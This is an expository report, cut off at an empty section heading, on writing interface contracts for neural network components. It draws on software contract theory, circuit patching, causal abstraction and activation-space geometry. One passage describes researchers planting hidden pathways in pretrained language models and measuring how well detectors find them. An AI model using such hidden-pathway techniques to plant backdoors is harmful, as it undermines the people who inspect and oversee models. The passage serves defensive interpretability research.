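# Interface contracts for parts of neural networks

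## Software contracts and the parts of a neural network

An interface contract is a written statement of what one part of a system needs from its inputs and what it delivers in return. Programmers have written them for pieces of software since the late 1960s. With a contract, a team can call, repair or replace a piece of code without rereading everything around it. Neural networks, the programs behind language models and image classifiers, also have parts, but those parts come without a specification. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, which then produces the mechanisms inside the finished network. A small body of research asks whether someone can supply a specification, either by studying a trained network or by training a network to fit an existing one. Much of this work dates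 from 2026 and consists of preprints that nobody has yet replicated.

### Contracts in software

A module is a piece of a program that one person or team can be responsible for. Its interface is the part that other modules may use: the functions they can call, the data they must pass in and the data they get back.

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a program into modules. The program reads lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The natural division gives each processing step its own module: reading, rotating, sorting and printing. Each step works directly on tables that earlier steps left in memory, so a programmer who wants to pack the characters differently has to edit every module. In Parnas's alternative,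 only one module handles how lines are stored, and the others get a character by calling a function with a line number, a word number and a character number. Changing the memory layout then requires editing only that module.

Parnas called this criterion information hiding. Each module hides one design decision from the other modules, and its interface reveals as little as possible about how the module works. Parnas found that his own design did not fully meet this criterion. His interface for the rotation module fixed the order of the rotations, which the callers did not need, and this ruled out some good ways of building the system.

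At its most basic, an interface fixes the type of the data, such as "whole number" or "text", but a value can have the right type and still be unacceptable. The documentation of the programming language Eiffel, *Design by Contract (tm), Assertions and Exceptions*, gives the example of a bank account function, deposit, that adds a whole number, sum, to the balance. A type check accepts a sum of −50. The Eiffel contract therefore adds a precondition, which the caller must satisfy (sum is at least 0), and a postcondition, which the function must then satisfy (the new balance equals the old balance plus sum).

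The standard notation for this is the Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C the code and Q the postcondition. For the bank account:

{sum ≥ 0} deposit(sum) {balance = old balance + sum}

The triple means that if P holds before C runs, Q holds afterwards. Hoare (1969) introduced it in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* with the braces around the program; later work such as *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023) puts them around the conditions. A triple guarantees nothing when P is false, so deposit(−50) may do anything. It also covers only runs that finish. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and when y = 0 the subtraction never ends, but the triple is still true. The limit to runs that finish matters little for what follows, because one pass through an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and always ends.

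Bertrand Meyer developed preconditions and postconditions into a method called design by contract, which Huisman's *Design by Contract* dates to 1986. Its most practical feature is that it shows which code is at fault. If a precondition fails, the bug is in the caller; if the precondition held and the postcondition fails, the bug is in the function. Huisman distinguishes two ways of enforcing a contract. A programmer can add checks that run with the program, which catch violations on the inputs that occur, or can prove that the conditions hold at every call. The difference between the two is much larger when the function is part of a neural network, made up of a few million learned numbers.

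### The parts of a neural network

A neural network computes in layers. A simple layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by learned weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function and outputs a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. In this report, "component" means any part of a network that someone treats as a unit, whether a layer, a block of layers or something smaller.

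Most of the research concerns transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back. Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token's vector separately. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from some tokens to others.

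The residual stream makes contracts awkward because all communication between layers goes through it and many neurons share its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Attention heads can avoid interfering with each other by writing to separate subspaces, often of only 64 or 128 dimensions, but the architecture does not force them to. The stream closely resembles the design that Parnas rejected, in which every module reads a shared store directly, with no function call to hide the layout.

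The other property is that individual coordinates of the stream have no built-in meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, gives a network with exactly the same behaviour. Coordinate 1 will hold different information in the two networks.

Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions instead of coordinates. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a feature as a direction in activation space that corresponds to an interpretable concept. The definition is not settled, and an earlier review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), calls the notion "central yet elusive". One complication is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Another is that the architecture's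 components do not correspond to single functions. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that individual neurons and attention heads respond to several kinds of input, and that some representations may span several layers.

A circuit is an attempt to draw the boundaries elsewhere. If heads and MLPs are the nodes of a graph, with an edge wherever one node's output feeds into another, a circuit is a subgraph that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies one of the simplest behaviours, copying, in which the model is given A B C D … A B C and should continue with D.

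Researchers usually find circuits by patching, which takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researcher stores every activation. In the corrupt run, it processes an altered prompt that lacks the cue for the right answer. In the patched run, the researcher moves one component's activation from one run into the other, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures how the output changes. Noising puts a corrupt activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary, while denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupt run to test whether it is sufficient.

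Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input. Researchers can ablate everything outside a circuit to measure its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full network's performance. The kind of ablation used can change which circuit a search returns.

A behaviour can also have more than one circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 copying circuits from five language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with one group of tokens also helped on the others, and a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest. The search therefore seems to pick one of many equivalent subgraphs,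 rather than finding separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens. This makes it hard to attach a contract to *the* copying circuit. It is less of a problem if the contract covers only inputs and outputs, since several subgraphs can meet the same contract, just as several programs can implement deposit.

### Shape, region and meaning

An interface inside a network is the point where one component's output becomes another's input, together with what both components may rely on there. The producer is the component that writes the activation, and the consumer is the component that reads it. A packet is an activation in the format that the interface prescribes.

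A contract at such a point can have three levels of strength. A shape contract specifies how many numbers a packet contains, a region contract also specifies which values those numbers may take, and a meaning contract specifies what the values stand for. The bank account has all three levels: sum is a whole number, is at least 0, and is an amount in cents. The Eiffel contract doesn't state the unit, so a caller who counts in euros will pass every check and credit the wrong amount.

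The smallest neural example needs a packet of two numbers. Producer A transmits one bit by writing +1 on coordinate 1 if the bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, leaving coordinate 2 at zero. The consumer returns the sign of coordinate 1, so it always recovers the bit. Producer B writes the same bit on coordinate 2 instead, and Producer C writes it on coordinate 1 with the signs reversed.

| Producer | Packet for bit 1 | Packet for bit 0 | Contains two numbers | Coordinate 1 is +1 or −1 | Consumer's output for bits 1 and 0 |
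|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (+1, 0) | (−1, 0) | yes | yes | +1, −1 |
| B | (0, +1) | (0, −1) | yes | no | 0, 0 |
| C | (−1, 0) | (+1, 0) | yes | yes | −1, +1 |

Producer B passes the shape check, but the consumer now returns the same answer whatever the bit is. In a real network, coordinate 1 would probably hold a small leftover value instead of an exact zero, and the consumer would return the sign of that value. B would work as well as A with a consumer that reads coordinate 2. An adapter, a small map between the two components that swaps the coordinates, would also fix the mismatch.

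A region contract catches B only if its author knew which coordinate mattered. "Coordinate 1 is +1 or −1" rejects B, but "both numbers lie between −1 and +1" accepts it. No region contract can accept A and reject C, because the two emit the same pair of vectors, yet with C the consumer is always wrong. Rejecting C requires a meaning contract, which states that coordinate 1 is +1 when the bit is 1 and −1 when the bit is 0. A program can check shape and region from the packet alone, but to check meaning it also needs the bit that the packet was supposed to carry.

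The example is artificial, but it relies on the same freedom to rotate that Elhage and colleagues describe. A's packets become B's after a quarter turn and C's after a half turn. If the producer and consumer train together, the network performs equally well on the task with any of the three conventions, and which one it learns can depend on chance.

Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, measured something similar in small trained networks. Eight models with identical architectures learned to look up the value for a given key, and each had to pass its intermediate result through a packet of four numbers. Four models trained on the task alone. The other four also received a training signal that tied the packet to a shared four-class code. All eight reached 100% accuracy on their own. Bagheri then fed packets from one model into another in the same group, without an adapter.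 Accuracy stayed at 100% in the group with the shared code and fell to 35.65% in the group without it.

The models are tiny (2,816 parameters each), there are only 12 ordered pairs per group, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 28 to 100 percentage points. The group with the shared code also had extra supervision, so the experiment does not establish that a shared code is the only way to get transfer. It does show that perfect task performance and a matching packet shape are not enough for two networks to exchange packets.

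### What the contracts are wanted for

The most immediate use of contracts is checking. Hoare complained in 1969 that programmers try a reasonable variety of cases and then believe that the program will always work. Developers of neural networks mostly still work this way, and they test the whole network, so a failure does not reveal which part caused it. A contract at an internal interface would let them locate the fault as Meyer's method does, in the producer if the packet was invalid and in the consumer if the packet was valid but the answer was wrong. It would also define conformance precisely as meeting the contract in every case it covers, rather than passing tests on a sample.

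Contracts matter more when a component is reused, because it then receives inputs that its first developers never tried. The Eiffel documentation attributes the $500 million crash of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 to the incorrect reuse of a software module from Ariane 4, and concludes that reuse without a documented contract is worse than no reuse. Anyone who reuses a layer or circuit from one neural network in another currently does so without such a contract.

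Replacement is the converse case, where the component changes and its surroundings stay the same. Hoare observed that a programmer may always replace a subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. Bagheri wants teams to be able to do the same with networks. A team could train a better encoder (the part that turns raw input into an internal representation) months after training the consumer (the part that uses that representation), and plug it in without retraining the consumer.

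The others depend on naming, since nobody can check or replace a component without first saying which one is meant. The obvious name is an address, such as "the output of block 2". Bagheri chose a packet location in two-block models and used the same address in four-block models. He then patched packets at that location within a single model and scored the result on a scale where 1 is the model's performance on clean input and 0 is its performance on corrupted input. The average fell to 0.685 and the worst case to 0.190. Naming the location by its role, as the final state of the query, restored reliable patching across the depths and widths he tested. An address identifies a place in one particular network, so a component can keep its name when the network around it changes only if the name refers to what the component does.

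## What a contract must say for components to compose

Programming languages use types to stop programmers from joining parts that do not fit. In a 2015 essay, *Neural Networks, Types, and Functional Programming*, Chris Olah suggested that representations do a similar job inside neural networks. A type is a way to encode some kind of data in a number of bits, and a representation is a way to encode it in a number of dimensions. Just as two functions fit together only if the first returns the type that the second takes, two layers fit together only if they agree on the representation between them. Layers of the same network normally agree because they were trained together.

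The analogy helps explain some familiar designs. A recurrent network applies one layer repeatedly to its own output, so the layer's output must use the same representation as its input, just as a function applied repeatedly to its own output must return the type it takes. But the essay is speculative and reports no experiments. Neural networks also have no compiler to reject mismatched types before the network runs, so a layer accepts any vector of the right length and computes something from it, as the consumer in the one-bit example did with the packets of Producers B and C.

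### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers who verify large systems cannot examine every combination of parts, so they reason about each part separately. Their usual method is assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component gets an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour, and the guarantee has to hold only while the assumption does. Benveniste and colleagues, in *Contracts for System Design* (2018), treat both as sets of behaviours. If A is the assumption, G the guarantee and M the set of everything the component can do, the component meets its contract when

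M ∩ A ⊆ G.

Every possible behavior of the component satisfies the guarantee in any environment the assumption permits. A Hoare triple has the same form, with the precondition as the assumption and the postcondition as the guarantee.

In this notation, one component can safely replace another if its contract assumes no more than the old one and guarantees no less. For example, an image encoder that handles both blurred and sharp photographs can replace one that needs sharp photographs. The replacement is unsafe if the new encoder sometimes emits packets outside the range the old contract guarantees, even if it performs well with the consumer it was trained with.

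In *Interface Theories for Component-Based Design* (2001), de Alfaro and Henzinger count two interfaces as compatible if the components can work together in at least one environment. The combined component then keeps any assumptions that its environment must still satisfy. Suppose a consumer needs coordinate 1 to be nonzero, and a producer ensures this for every image except a blank one. The two are compatible, and the combined component assumes that it never receives a blank image. De Alfaro and Henzinger also wanted teams to be able to refine compatible interfaces separately and still have the results fit together, which is what Bagheri wants for neural networks.

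Assume-guarantee arguments need extra care when components depend on each other in a loop, because the proof of each component's guarantee may assume the other's. One pass through a feedforward network has no loops, so the simple form of the argument is enough here.

### Producer and consumer conformance

Bagheri applies this pattern to packets. His definitions start from a task that splits into two steps. The producer receives an input u, and Bagheri calls the information in u that matters for the rest of the task the semantic state, s. The consumer receives a packet that carries s and a continuation c, which is whatever else it needs to finish, such as a question that arrives after the producer has sent the packet. The required output is F(s, c). Bagheri does not claim that every task splits this way, or that a task splits in only one way.

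For each state s, the contract specifies a validity set Z_s, which contains all the packets that count as carrying s. The two components then have separate obligations:

- **Producer conformance:** for every valid input u with state s, the producer emits a packet in Z_s.
- **Strong consumer conformance:** for every state s, every packet in Z_s and every permitted continuation c, the consumer returns F(s, c).

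In the one-bit example, let Z_1 contain every packet whose first coordinate is at least 0.5, and Z_0 every packet whose first coordinate is at most −0.5, with the second coordinate free. The continuation is an instruction to repeat or flip the bit, so F(1, repeat) = 1 and F(1, flip) = 0. Producer A, which writes (+1, 0) for a 1 and (−1, 0) for a 0, conforms, but Producer C, which reverses the signs, does not. A consumer conforms if it reads the sign of the first coordinate and then follows the instruction.

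A consumer that reads the sign of the *sum* of the coordinates gets every packet from Producer A right, because A leaves the second coordinate at zero. But (0.6, −0.9) is also a valid packet for a 1, and its sum is −0.3, so this consumer reads it as a 0 and violates the contract. In Bagheri's definition, "strong" means that the consumer must handle every valid packet, including those that no existing producer emits.

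If both obligations hold, every producer works with every consumer. The proof takes three lines:

1. Take any valid input u with state s, and let z be the packet that the producer emits. By producer conformance, z is in Z_s.
2. By strong consumer conformance, the consumer returns F(s, c) for every packet in Z_s and every permitted c, and so it does for z.
3. The output is therefore F(s, c), which is the required one.

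Hoare's rule for chaining two pieces of code uses the postcondition of the first as the precondition of the second. The proof doesn't depend on which producer or consumer is involved. Without a shared contract, someone has to test all 100 pairings of 10 producers and 10 consumers. A shared contract reduces this to 20 checks, one per component, and an eleventh producer adds one check instead of ten.

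But each of those 20 checks is much harder than a pair test, because it has to cover all valid inputs, or all valid packets and continuations, and no finite sample can cover a continuous set. Bagheri states that his proposition is conditional. It does not show that training ever produces a conforming component, or that anyone could verify one in reasonable time. In one of his experiments, eight models exchanged packets without error but scored only 93.75% on idealised packets for the same states.

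If the validity sets Z_s and Z_t share a packet, a deterministic consumer has to give the same answer for both states when it receives that packet, so the contract is impossible to meet unless F(s, c) = F(t, c) for every c. In the example, (0, 0) cannot belong to both Z_1 and Z_0. Wider validity sets allow producers more error but require consumers to handle more packets. If each Z_s contains a single packet, a consumer has to learn only one vector per state, but a trained producer will hardly ever output that vector exactly.

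One way to define the sets is to publish a decoder, a fixed map that reads the state off a packet, and accept every packet it reads correctly. Bagheri warns that this may accept too much. One of his decoders maps 16 numbers to 12, so a packet can change in at least four independent directions without changing the decoder's output. A consumer may still react to those changes.

The contract does not restrict the inside of each component. A developer can rotate a consumer's internal coordinates, as Elhage and colleagues describe, without affecting its conformance. The freedom to rotate coordinates causes problems only at the packet.

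### When components are only nearly right

Trained components make mistakes, and when several run in sequence, the effect of small failures depends on the kind of interface.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*, replaced the blocks of trained language models with logic circuits that pass discrete states to each other, one state per token. Number the blocks from 0 to n − 1, and let the final readout, which picks the answer, be stage n. For an input x, let τ_m(x) be the correct state at the entrance to stage m. The contract error ε_m is the probability, over inputs, that stage m returns the wrong result when it receives the correct state. For the readout, the wrong result is a wrong answer. Li and colleagues prove that

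Pr[final answer wrong] ≤ ε_0 + ε_1 + … + ε_n.

To see why, suppose no stage fails in this sense on a given input. Block 0 receives the correct state by definition. If block m receives the correct state, it returns the correct state for stage m + 1, because it does not fail. By induction, every stage receives the correct state, including the readout, so the final answer is right. A wrong answer therefore requires at least one failure, and the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the stages' failure probabilities (the union bound).

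If four blocks and a readout each fail on 1% of inputs, the whole system is wrong on at most 5%. At least one stage would fail on 4.9% of inputs if the failures were independent, and on 1% if all five stages failed on the same inputs. The bound holds however the failures overlap, but it requires measuring every ε_m on the inputs the system will receive in use. It becomes useless for long chains of poor components, since 50 stages at 2% each give a bound of 100%.

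Li and colleagues credit the result to their definition of an interface, which treats two states as equal if they differ in nothing the next circuit reads. This definition makes the individual errors smaller, but the proof would work for any notion of equality, including exact equality between ordinary activations. However, two lists of real numbers almost never match exactly, so every ε_m would then be close to 1 and the bound would be true but useless.

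For ordinary activations it makes more sense to measure how far off they are. Let d(m) be the distance between the activation that stage m actually receives and the correct one. Stage m contributes to the next distance in two ways. It may be slightly wrong even on the correct activation, by at most e. It may also amplify the error it receives, by a factor of at most L (the stage's Lipschitz constant). Adding the two gives

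d(m+1) ≤ L·d(m) + e.

If the first activation is exact, the bound after k stages is e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)). The table shows this bound for e = 0.01.

| Amplification L | 1 stage | 2 stages | 3 stages | 4 stages | 5 stages | 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 10.23 |

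At L = 2, five stages that are each accurate to 0.01 can end up 0.31 away from the right value, and ten stages can be off by more than 10. These are worst cases, and in a real network errors may partly cancel or point in directions that don't affect later layers. An error in the last activation changes the answer only if it is large enough to make another answer score higher. The figures are also distances, while the 5% above is a share of inputs, so the two are not directly comparable, but they grow differently with depth.

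Validity sets can give the additive bound with continuous packets. If every packet in Z_s counts as correct, a small deviation inside the set is not an error, and the next component starts with no error. This requires each component to map every packet in one validity set to a packet in the right set at the next interface. Suppose the sets allow a deviation of 0.02. A component with L = 2 and e = 0.01 can turn that into 2 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05, which is outside the tolerance. Each component therefore has to shrink the differences within a set. Taking a sign does this, since 0.6 and 0.9 both become +1, and so does rounding to the nearest allowed state. A digital logic gate does the same when it accepts a range of voltages as a 1 and outputs a clean 1.

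### What an activation means

Everything so far takes the state s as given. That is reasonable for a designed interface, because the designer decides what the packets stand for. With an existing network, someone has to find out what the activations stand for, and the main formal tool for this is causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define when a neural network or brain carries out a particular algorithm.

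The running example is a task from research on animal cognition. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B1 is 1 if the first pair matches, B2 is 1 if the second pair matches, and the answer is yes if B1 = B2.

Geiger and colleagues give a small hand-built network that does this. Two of its hidden units compute max(0, x3 − x4) and max(0, x4 − x3), where x3 and x4 are the objects in the second pair, coded as 0 or 1. Both units are zero if the objects match; otherwise, exactly one is positive. Patching can test whether these two units stand for B2. The network is given a matching first pair and a mismatched second pair, so it answers no. The two units are then overwritten with the values they take on an input whose second pair matches.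 In the algorithm, setting B2 to 1 changes the answer to yes. If the units stand for B2, the network's answer must change too, and it does.

The general definition requires this for a whole set of interventions. Let τ translate states of the network N into states of the algorithm H, and let ω translate interventions on N into interventions on H. Then H is an abstraction of N if, for every intervention i in the set,

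τ(Run(N with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. Several versions of this definition exist, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats many of them as special cases of one. The useful version for contracts is constructive abstraction, which assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that without this assignment, this equality establishes that the network and algorithm agree, but not where in the network each variable is.

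Once a variable has a location and a translation, the activations that translate to a given value form something close to a validity set. In the hand-built network, Geiger and colleagues translate the two units into B2 by checking whether they are equal. The pair (5, 5) would therefore count as a match, but the next layer uses only the sum of the two units and treats a sum of 10 as a mismatch. The abstraction still holds because no input can produce (5, 5), and its definition covers only values that the network can produce. A contract must also cover packets from other producers, so its author would have to write "both units are zero" instead of "the units are equal".

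Geiger and colleagues also discuss when an activation counts as a representation. It must carry information about some property, the system must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. The last condition is hard to apply when fitting algorithms to networks. If a network treats one particular mismatched pair as a match, the original algorithm no longer fits it perfectly, but a modified algorithm that includes the mistake does. Calling the network's behaviour an error means preferring the algorithm that fits slightly worse. A contract avoids this problem if its author writes it before anyone looks at the network, because any departure from the contract is then an error.

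### Can any network be made to fit any algorithm?

Trained networks rarely look like the hand-built one. When Geiger and a different group of colleagues studied a network that had learned the pairs task, they found no groups of neurons that corresponded to B1 and B2. The algorithm fitted only after they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer. This raises the question of which changes of coordinates to allow.

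A circuit from the 2025 paper shows the difficulty. It computes D1, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and D2, which is already the final answer. No variable records whether the *second* pair matches. An observer can still define B2 as 1 when D1 = D2 and 0 otherwise, and this always gives the right value. In terms of B1 and B2, the circuit is the original algorithm. But interventions become strange, because forcing a value on B1 alone requires overwriting D1 and also replacing the rule that computes D2. Geiger and colleagues leave open whether such a circuit really implements the algorithm.

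*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) turns this worry into a theorem about alignment maps, which are invertible functions that change the coordinates of a layer before the researcher looks for variables in it. If any such map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. It also assumes that the network is large enough for its neurons to line up with the algorithm's variables in the right order.

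The assumptions suggest why the theorem holds. The network only has to give each input a distinct activation, because a sufficiently complicated map can then assign to that activation whatever value the algorithm's variable has on that input. After a swap, the inverse map can return any activation that makes the rest of the network produce the algorithm's answer, and at least one such activation exists.

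Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. They trained alignment maps of increasing complexity and measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. On the pairs task, the apparent location of the two equality variables depended on the map. Rotations found them much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but with a nonlinear map the difference between layers disappeared, and accuracy exceeded 80% even for an untrained network with random weights.

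They repeated this with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. Nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size, and could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learn the task. Since nonlinear maps can reach 100% accuracy on a network with random weights, that accuracy is no evidence that a network uses the algorithm.

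One reply is to restrict the maps. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a permitted class of maps, and most researchers permit only linear ones. The results of Sutter and colleagues give this some support. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only at the end of training, roughly when the model became able to do the task, so a high score with a linear map is informative. However, the restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained language model that stores such a variable nonlinearly, but small recurrent networks do, and Sutter and colleagues consider the wider evidence for nonlinear encoding strong.

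Linear maps can mislead as well. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some find spurious causal pathways, in which an unrelated feature behaves like the variable the researcher is looking for. In one of its tasks, the grammatical gender of the subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were too weak for some tasks, but more flexible linear maps made false discoveries more likely. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts its linear maps further, so that they cannot make a vector longer, but notes that two given models can still have more than one valid alignment between them.

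Another reply is that the theorem proves only that a map exists, whereas researchers must learn one from limited data and can test it on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues also want to tie these questions to generalisation and prediction. Testing on new inputs helps less than it may seem to, because Sutter and colleagues measured their accuracies on held-out examples, and the maps for untrained networks passed. A harder test would use inputs of a different kind from the map's training data.

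Contracts can answer the objection better by fixing the map in advance. Under the theorem, the researcher can choose a map after seeing the network. Under Bagheri's protocols, the function that turns a model's internal state into a packet is public, and nobody may fit it to a particular model. A network with random weights would then almost certainly fail, because nobody could adjust the map to make it pass. This protection covers only networks trained for the interface. For a network that already exists, the researcher still has to search for the map, and the objection applies in full.

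## Why it is hard to say what activations a component expects

The contract for deposit was easy to write because its author knew what a deposit was. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a component of a trained network, so its precondition has to come from observation. The obvious method is to run the network on many inputs, record the activations that reach the component, and accept any activation that resembles the recordings. This method is limited because it is unclear what should count as resembling, and because the recordings depend on the rest of the network.

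### Activations that can occur

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the activations that can occur at all. If h_i(x) is the activation of layer i on input x, the reachable activation space of a network with L layers, for a set of inputs X, is

H(X) = {(h_1(x), …, h_L(x)) : x in X}.

The reachable set at a single interface is every h_i(x) that some input in X produces. This definition doesn't list the activations, and recordings cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens. The set also depends on every layer before the interface, so a new producer changes what the consumer receives even if the inputs stay the same.

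One shortcut is to record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate and accept anything in between, which gives a box. The box can include activations that no input produces, as in a toy network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results, so it returns x. If x lies between −1 and 1, the reachable set is a line segment, but the smallest box around it is a square, because the box allows the first and third values to vary separately. The square contains (1, 0, −1), which no input produces. The network returns −1 for it, but there is no correct output to compare this with, since the first value comes from the input 1 and the third from the input −1.

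Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that, for almost any shape the activations fill, mixing coordinates from different points can give a point outside it. If the activations fill a disc of radius r, the points (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the centre, lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Only a box with sides parallel to the axes always contains the mixed points. For any other shape, a contract that checks each coordinate separately also accepts points outside the shape, and this excess grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A disc fills 79% of the square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25% of its box, and the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, a language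 model from 2019, has 768 dimensions.

A surplus does no harm if the consumer handles it sensibly, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a case where the consumer does not. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four pretrained language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A pathway does nothing on any ordinary prompt in the benchmark, but patching an activation can switch it on, and it then pushes the answer in one direction. In the hardest version, the pathway acts through 128 existing neurons, each clipped to the range it covers on ordinary prompts, so only the combination of values is abnormal.

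Liu and Chen then looked for patches that had produced the right answer only because of a planted pathway. One of their detectors forces every later neuron back into its ordinary range and measures how much of the answer disappears, which amounts to enforcing a box contract. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random bad patch above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the pathway pushed neurons out of their ranges, the detector scored 0.82 to 1.00. With the clipped neurons, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that first moves each layer's activation towards the nearest natural ones scored 0.73 to 0.85 in five of six combinations of model and task, but 0.48 in the sixth. Because Liu and Chen planted the pathways themselves, the experiment shows that a box contract can miss such a pathway, but not how often it would.

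Another option is to accept any activation close to a recorded one. Liu and Chen tested two ways of measuring this closeness. On a pronoun task, both did worse than guessing, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, because patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to the natural activations than legitimate patches did.

Plain distance weights all directions equally, but the next layer is more sensitive to some directions than others. If that layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 changes nothing, however long v is. In the toy network, the first hidden value could be a million without changing the output. Grant and colleagues call such departures from the natural activations harmless, and call other departures pernicious if they activate pathways that the network does not otherwise use. A good precondition would therefore be very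 loose in some directions and very tight in others, but we can't tell from recordings alone which directions should be loose.

### Coordinates that can change

Even a well-chosen region is only valid for one set of coordinates. If the producer ends by multiplying by a matrix W₁ and the consumer begins by multiplying by W₂, then for any invertible matrix R

W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁).

The rotations that Elhage and colleagues describe preserve lengths and angles, but other choices of R may not. For example, if R multiplies coordinate 1 by 10 and divides coordinate 2 by 10, a deviation of 0.02 becomes 0.2 in coordinate 1 and 0.002 in coordinate 2. A tolerance such as "within 0.02 of the correct packet" therefore means little until someone specifies the coordinates.

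In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) inserted such a map into a small trained network that classifies handwritten digits, and put the map's inverse into the final layer. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two activations, a common measure of how alike they are, changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after, and found an overlap (neighbours in both lists, divided by neighbours in either) of 0.72. This means that about 1.6 of the ten neighbours changed, or 16%, though Cain reads it as 28%. With a stronger stretch, in a small image classifier, 37% of activations got a different nearest neighbour, again with identical predictions. Cain changed only one layer in each network, and notes that the residual connections and normalisation layers of larger transformers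 may add further structure.

Teams could agree on standard coordinates. Cain suggests whitening, which transforms the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. This fixes the scale but doesn't determine the rotation, because whitened activations remain white under any rotation. The transformation also depends on the inputs used to measure the variation.

A nonlinearity at the interface removes most of the freedom. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero. Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves alone, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Without the rotation, ReLU would have given (1, 0). In general, a change of coordinates R before the ReLU is only possible if some matrix S after it has the same effect, so that ReLU(Rz) = S·ReLU(z) for every z. This restricts R severely:

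1. Let z be −1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. ReLU(z) is zero, so ReLU(Rz) must be zero too, and column i of R has no negative entries.
2. Let z be +1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The equation now says that column i of S equals column i of R.
3. Let z be +1 in position i and −t in position j. The equation requires ReLU(column i − t·column j) to equal column i for every positive t. This fails if the two columns are both positive in the same row.

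Each row of R therefore has exactly one positive entry and zeros elsewhere, so R can only reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a positive number. Other nonlinearities permit other changes. With tanh, for example, a neuron can change sign, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) develops a general theory of how such symmetries lead to different networks that compute the same function.

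A contract on the neurons just after a ReLU only has to specify their order and scale, whereas a contract on the residual stream has to specify a whole coordinate system. But single neurons often respond to several kinds of input, so the coordinates that are easiest to specify are not necessarily meaningful.

### Directions that several components share

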